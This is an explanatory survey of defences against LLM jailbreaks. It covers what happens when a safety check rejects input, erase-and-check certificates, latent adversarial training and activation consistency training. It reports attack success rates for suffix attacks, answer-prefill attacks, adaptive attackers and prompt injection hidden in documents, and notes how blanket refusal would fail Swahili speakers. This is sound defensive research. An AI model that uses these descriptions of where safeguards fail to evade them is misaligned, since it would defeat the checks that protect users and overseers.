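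### What happens after a rejection

Ruchkin and colleagues mention three possible responses to an alarm: switching to a backup controller, making a recovery manoeuvre, or asking a human for help. A language model can refuse or send the request to a slower second check. The fallback has its own failures, so the overall rate of unsafe outcomes is

P(accepted and unsafe) + P(rejected) × P(fallback unsafe, given rejection).

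If the check rejects 2% of inputs and the fallback is unsafe on 5% of those, the system is unsafe on 0.1% of all inputs, even if the network is safe on every input the check accepts.

Refusal is an imperfect fallback. A service that refused everything flagged by Feng and colleagues' original distance check would have been useless to Swahili speakers. Refusal can also come too late. If the check first rejects an activation at the 300th token of an answer, the user may already have read the first 299, unless the service withholds the text until the answer is complete. A system that acts for a user may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

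Someone other than the user could also trigger the fallback deliberately, for example by putting unusual text in a document so that assistants refuse to process it. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but a vehicle that stops in traffic whenever it detects an odd pattern may be dangerous.

### Certificates over text

A defence can describe which texts it covers instead of which activations are safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this with a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, the procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

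Suppose an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P. If the filter recognises P as harmful, the procedure must reject P + α, whatever the suffix contains. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives the theorem

share of P + α rejected ≥ share of P that the filter recognises, for every α of at most d tokens.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, and measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small DistilBERT-based classifier they trained for this purpose. Used on its own, that classifier labelled every harmful request safe after an attack with 20-token suffixes.

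The theorem holds for any filter, including one that reads activations. It holds no matter where the suffix pushes the activations of the full prompt, because the procedure also computes the activations of the plain request. A developer with a good activation-based detector for plain requests could therefore obtain a certificate against short suffixes without fitting a region to attacked prompts.

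The certificate requires a lot of computation when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The table shows how many times the procedure runs the filter for a 100-token prompt.

| Where the added tokens can be | Up to 6 added tokens | Up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 1.3 billion | more than 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues found that the DistilBERT filter took an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens.

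More filter runs also create more chances of a false alarm. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, 21 runs would produce a false alarm about 2% of the time and 1,811 runs about 84%. Real errors are correlated, and training on shortened prompts reduces false alarms. The DistilBERT version still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens. However, ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and real users' harmless requests may be harder to recognise.

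The certificate's main limitation is that it covers only added tokens. It doesn't cover a harmful request that someone has reworded, translated or encoded, because erasing tokens can't recover the original. It also assumes that the filter recognises the plain request, so the proved property may still not match real harm. But the set of texts it covers is exact and comes from a description of the attacker, not from a sample of activations.

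### Training the model on attacked activations

Developers can also train the model to behave well over a wider range of activations, so that safety depends less on detecting when an input leaves the region. In *latent adversarial training*, an optimiser repeatedly searches for a change of limited size to the residual stream that makes the model likely to produce a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

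In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the activations of prompt tokens at four layers during training, with a separate cap on the change at each layer. On Llama-3-8B, they combined this with similar training on token embeddings. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 19.7% to 0.9% with the combined training and to 3.9% with ordinary refusal training. For an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's answer, the success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8% with the combined training and to 13.5% with refusal training. The combined training lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

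These are 2024 results on an older model, and they don't separate the effect of changing activations from that of changing embeddings. More importantly, a search for bad changes within the cap can miss some, and it covers only the training prompts. A jailbreak can also move activations further than the cap allows. Training enlarges the region developers have tested, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe there. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand, though they described this as relatively difficult.

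*Activation consistency training* uses real prompts instead of artificial changes. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair a plain prompt with an attacked version of it. They train the model to minimise

the sum over layers and shared positions of ‖h_new(attacked) − h_old(plain)‖²,

where h_old comes from the original model and h_new from the one in training. The shared positions are typically about six tokens just before the answer, such as the markers that end the user's turn.

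If this training worked perfectly, disguised requests would have the same activations at those positions as plain ones, and any check or correction that handles the plain requests there would also handle the disguised ones. But the loss is an average over training pairs, only about 100 of them for jailbreaks, so it doesn't limit how far the activations of a newly disguised request can be from those of its plain version.

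Shah and colleagues tested the method on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After training, fixed jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five. They also trained a separate adaptive attacker model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time on undefended models but almost never on three of the defended ones. MMLU accuracy fell by a few points.

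The method was less reliable against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to take over the model's task. The comparison method trained the model to reproduce its original answers instead of its activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the comparison method did better on a benchmark of fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% after activation training. It did worse against the adaptive attacker, which was tested on a different benchmark and succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 37.0% after activation training. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods stopped nearly all fixed injections, but neither was reliable against the adaptive attacker.
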